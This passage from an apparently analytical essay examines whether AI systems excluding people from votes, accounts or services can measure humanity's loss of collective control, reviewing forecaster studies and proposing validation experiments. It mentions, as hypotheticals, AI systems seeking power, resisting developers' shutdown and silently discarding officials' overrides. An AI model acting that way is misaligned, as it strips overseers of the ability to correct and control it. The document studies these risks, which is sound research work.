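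The same person had given a very different answer two months earlier. In the first round, where forecasters spent about a minute on each question, this person's answers gave administrative disempowerment 1.8 per cent of the maximum. The wording didn't change between the rounds. Across all the superforecasters and all the 2030 questions that they rated twice, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.31. Although twenty minutes of thought probably produces a better forecast than one minute, and events in between may have changed some minds, the ratings failed what Campbell and Fiske would call a test of reliability.

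McCaslin and colleagues also tested whether the average ratings of any two questions differed by more than chance would explain. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no two questions did in either group. They found that their 2030 questions were together nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting sites (*p* = .025). This supports their method of writing questions, but it isn't evidence for any particular question.

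The experts' result is slightly more robust. An outlier strengthened it too, by giving the event a 5 per cent chance and indicating that they would triple their estimate of extinction risk if it happened. But after the researchers adjusted for some people giving higher ratings than others, the question still ranked first among the experts, while it fell to third among the superforecasters. Five people are still too few to establish what experts in general believe.

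### Extinction is a different outcome

Even a large and stable rating would not have tested the construct, because the outcome was extinction (fewer than 5,000 people alive), not disempowerment. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 10 per cent chance and lasting disempowerment a 20 per cent chance, rising to 60 per cent if the event happens. For her, the question has about 9 per cent of the maximum value as a predictor of disempowerment. If she also thinks that AI systems in charge would keep people alive, the event doesn't change her estimate of extinction risk, so the question has no value for predicting extinction.

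Real forecasters also have different expectations about the two outcomes. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI for eight weeks of discussion. All eight superforecasters in the later study took part. Each group estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future and dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 per cent. Such a shift of power resembles disenfranchisement much more than extinction does, and researchers could easily ask forecasters how a wave of frozen accounts would change their dates.

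Ratings of two other questions show how much the choice of outcome matters. HS50, a question about failing institutions, resolves positively if at least one of these happens by 2050:

- charitable giving by the richest 1 per cent of Americans falls by 40 per cent as a share of their wealth or income;
- the United States or the European Union drops 10 points on an index of perceived corruption;
- the share of countries that are autocracies, or of people living in them, rises by 40 per cent.

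Both groups rated the question about failing institutions at about a quarter of one per cent of the maximum, with relative risks of 1.0 and 0.9. Failing institutions may still contribute to disempowerment, because the question doesn't mention AI, and someone can reasonably think that corruption and autocracy weaken collective control without making extinction by AI more likely. A question's rating for predicting extinction is therefore not evidence for or against using it to measure disempowerment.

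ZA50, the question of whether developers will try to shut down a system after it seeks power, did better, reaching 1.59 per cent among the superforecasters and 3.00 per cent among the experts. The superforecasters' average was almost the same in the first round, at 1.71 per cent. The superforecasters gave the event a 38 per cent chance and the experts 54 per cent, no doubt partly because its deadline is 20 years later. On this evidence, ZA50 is a more dependable predictor of what forecasters believe about extinction than administrative disempowerment is. That makes sense, because the usual path from misaligned AI to extinction includes a system resisting its developers but need not include a frozen bank account.

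All these ratings also reflect beliefs. Someone who thought that eclipses cause wars would give eclipses a high value of information, and the formula would not correct the mistake. If forecasters predict distant events well, their ratings are indirect evidence about the world. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on some topics, experts beat simple extrapolation from past rates even over 25 years, though they were much less accurate at that range than over two years or less. But extinction by 2100 is three times as far away, and there are no past rates to extrapolate from. It is also not known how accurate people are at conditional forecasts.

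### Whether a warning would lower the risk

When McCaslin and colleagues announced the study, Will Aldred objected that a warning shot might lower the risk of extinction by frightening governments into acting. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, cautioned in reply that only four to six experts had rated each question. Morris also cited the earlier study with Rosenberg, in which deadly warning shots would have made worried participants less worried.

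The earlier study's results are less clear than that reply suggests. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting on "escalating warning shots" (two events with large and increasing numbers of deaths), then did so again in a longer exercise. They also considered whether investigators would find that AI had autonomously and intentionally changed or heavily influenced the result of a democratic election. The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, which included extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation.

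| Event by 2030 | Worried group: if it happens | If it doesn't | Sceptics: if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating warning shots, ten-minute forecast | 37% | 23% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots, longer forecast | 17% | 23% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| AI changes an election | 20% | 21% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

Morris's reply is consistent with the longer forecast, in which the worried group's estimate falls from 23 to 17 per cent, but in the ten-minute forecast it rises to 37 per cent. People may have thought of the political response only when they had more time. If so, that matters for the administrative disempowerment question, whose wording leaves that response out.

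The sceptics' estimates rose in every case, by a factor of 13 in the longer forecast. Learning that AI had killed a great many people would probably convince a sceptic that it is more dangerous than they thought. A worried person already believes that, and may learn more from how governments react. The election result is the closest to lost control, and it would have barely changed the worried group's estimates.

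A conditional estimate of this kind reflects what an event reveals about risk as well as what it causes, so it isn't a causal claim. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of new AI regulations, which might reduce risk but would also suggest that AI had become alarming enough for a government to pass them. A forecaster could therefore raise their estimate of risk on hearing of the regulations and still think them a good idea. Similarly, mass lockouts could raise the estimate by revealing that AI is dangerous and lower it by provoking a useful response.

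Researchers could separate the two effects by asking experts directly about the government response. Suppose an expert now puts the risk at 20 per cent. After a mass lockout, she would put it at 10 per cent if governments responded well and 40 per cent if they didn't. The lockout lowers her overall estimate only if she thinks the chance of a good response is above two-thirds. Two experts could agree on all three risks and still disagree about whether a lockout raises or lowers the overall risk, because one trusts governments more.

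Public forecasts can't yet show whether the events predict later harm. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* put the chance of extinction at 34 per cent if administrative disempowerment happens and 8 per cent if it doesn't, but only two people had traded on it. Traders also have less reason to bet on extinction, because they would be unlikely to collect if they were right.

### Scoring the same countries in several ways

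McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again after 2030 to see whether they changed their estimates as they had said they would. This would be a good test of whether the participants understand their own beliefs, but they could change their estimates exactly as predicted and still be wrong about what the event means.

A better test would use an outcome observable within a few years. Collective control is suitable because it varies from place to place. Researchers could score 40 countries every year from 2027 to 2032, including the same ten public bodies in each, such as the electoral registry and the benefits office. Following Campbell and Fiske, they would measure loss of control to AI and two things it might be confused with, each by methods that have little in common.

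| Construct | Event records | Expert ratings | Field tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control to AI | People whom AI systems exclude from votes, money or services | How freely officials can reject AI advice | Share of planted errors that staff stop; work they can do with the system off |
| State repression | People whom officials exclude for political reasons | Freedom to criticise the government | Whether critics and supporters get the same answer to identical applications |
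| Administrative failure | Outages and unprocessed cases | Competence of the civil service | Share of test applications that staff handle correctly |

The nine measures produce 36 correlations. Nine of these compare two methods of measuring the same construct, and they should be the highest. The most important question is whether the record of AI exclusions correlates more strongly with the ratings and field tests of lost control than with the records of repression and failure.

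A correlation with later loss of control isn't enough by itself. Suppose the record of AI exclusions correlates .40 with loss of control three years later, while repression correlates .50 with that loss and .75 with the exclusions. The correlation between exclusions and later loss, after taking repression into account, is

(.40 − .75 × .50) ÷ √[(1 − .75²)(1 − .50²)] ≈ .04.

Anyone who already had a measure of repression would gain almost nothing by adding the count of AI exclusions.

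The measure of later harm must not include the events used to predict it. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends banning any question whose criteria overlap with those of the outcome. If blocked votes were part of the later score for loss of control, a country that blocked votes every year would seem to confirm the prediction just by continuing to block them. The later score should therefore come from the field tests and ratings.

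Researchers should record the number of people excluded as well as whether a country passed a threshold. Suppose four out of 40 countries have a qualifying event, and a tenth of countries lose some control within three years whether or not they have one. The chance that at least two of the four lose control is then about 5 per cent. So even if half the countries with events lost control, five times the usual rate, the result would be barely distinguishable from chance.

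### Known cases and independent judges

No country has clearly lost collective control to AI, so researchers would have to create cases where they know whether control has been lost. They could set up 40 simulated benefits offices, each with real officials and an AI system that recommends decisions. In 20 offices chosen at random, the software would discard officials' overrides without notifying them. Judges who didn't know which offices these were would then apply the event criteria to the records.

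If the judges reported a mass exclusion in six of the 20 offices where officials had lost control and five of the 20 where they hadn't, the criteria would be useless for telling the two groups apart, even if they seemed reasonable. This experiment also comes close to the test Borsboom and colleagues would want, because the researchers change the attribute and see whether the measure changes with it. But an office that can't overrule its software is still part of a society that can switch the software off, so success would show only that the criteria detect local losses of control.

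Real cases are useful for finding false alarms. Two teams could score West Bengal's deleted voters, Vietnam's closed accounts and Australia's age limit for social media under each of the four attribution rules. The teams should have no contact and shouldn't see the expert ratings. Disagreement between them would limit how strongly the count could correlate with any other measure, since a measure's correlation with anything is at most the square root of its reliability. If the teams' counts correlate only .36, the count can't be expected to correlate above .60 even with a perfect measure of lost control.

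### Fixing the predictions in advance

With 36 correlations and four attribution rules, a researcher who looked at the data first could nearly always find an encouraging result. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought agree on bets in advance. Each school would stake its reputation by stating how far each result would change its mind, and a public scorecard would show whether it kept its word. Cronbach and Meehl require people who use a measure to accept roughly the same network of predictions. People who disagree about AI don't, but the bets would also help with this because each side can publish its own network.

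| Expectation about AI | Prediction about exclusions and control |
|---|---|
| Mass exclusions are an early warning | Countries with more AI exclusions lose more control over the next three years |
| Institutions gradually stop depending on people | Field tests get worse first; exclusions rise later or not at all |
| AI systems seize power suddenly | Exclusions stay near zero until control is lost |
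| AI remains an ordinary tool | Exclusions rise with the use of AI, but field tests don't get worse |

A bet should specify a number. Suppose a defender of the question thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that exclusions are an early warning. She agrees beforehand that a correlation below .10 with later loss, after controlling for repression, would be four times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right. If the correlation turns out to be .04, her estimate should fall to about 37 per cent. She could still argue that the study was too small, but she would have to explain why she didn't think so when she made the bet.

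### Results that would count against the question

Several results would be good evidence that the events are a poor proxy for lost collective control:

- The count of AI exclusions agrees better with repression or administrative failure than with the field tests of control.
- It adds nothing to a forecast of later control once researchers take repression, administrative failure and the spread of AI into account.
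- In the simulated offices, judges report exclusions about as often where officials can overrule the system as where they can't.
- Trained judges still disagree about who caused the exclusions after they have seen all the records.
- Field tests usually get worse years before the exclusions begin.

The last of these would mean the count can't serve as an early warning, though exclusions could still be a late symptom of lost control. Disagreement between judges would be a reason to rewrite the criteria before abandoning them. The first three would be more damaging, because clearer wording can't fix a count that responds to the wrong thing.

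A finding that control improves after mass exclusions would be harder to interpret. The events might have nothing to do with loss of control, or they might have been genuine warnings that people acted on. Researchers would need to record what happened in between, such as court rulings, new laws and ministries withdrawing their systems. If control improved only where people had responded, that would favour the second explanation. It would not be conclusive, because countries that respond well to a warning probably had more control to begin with.
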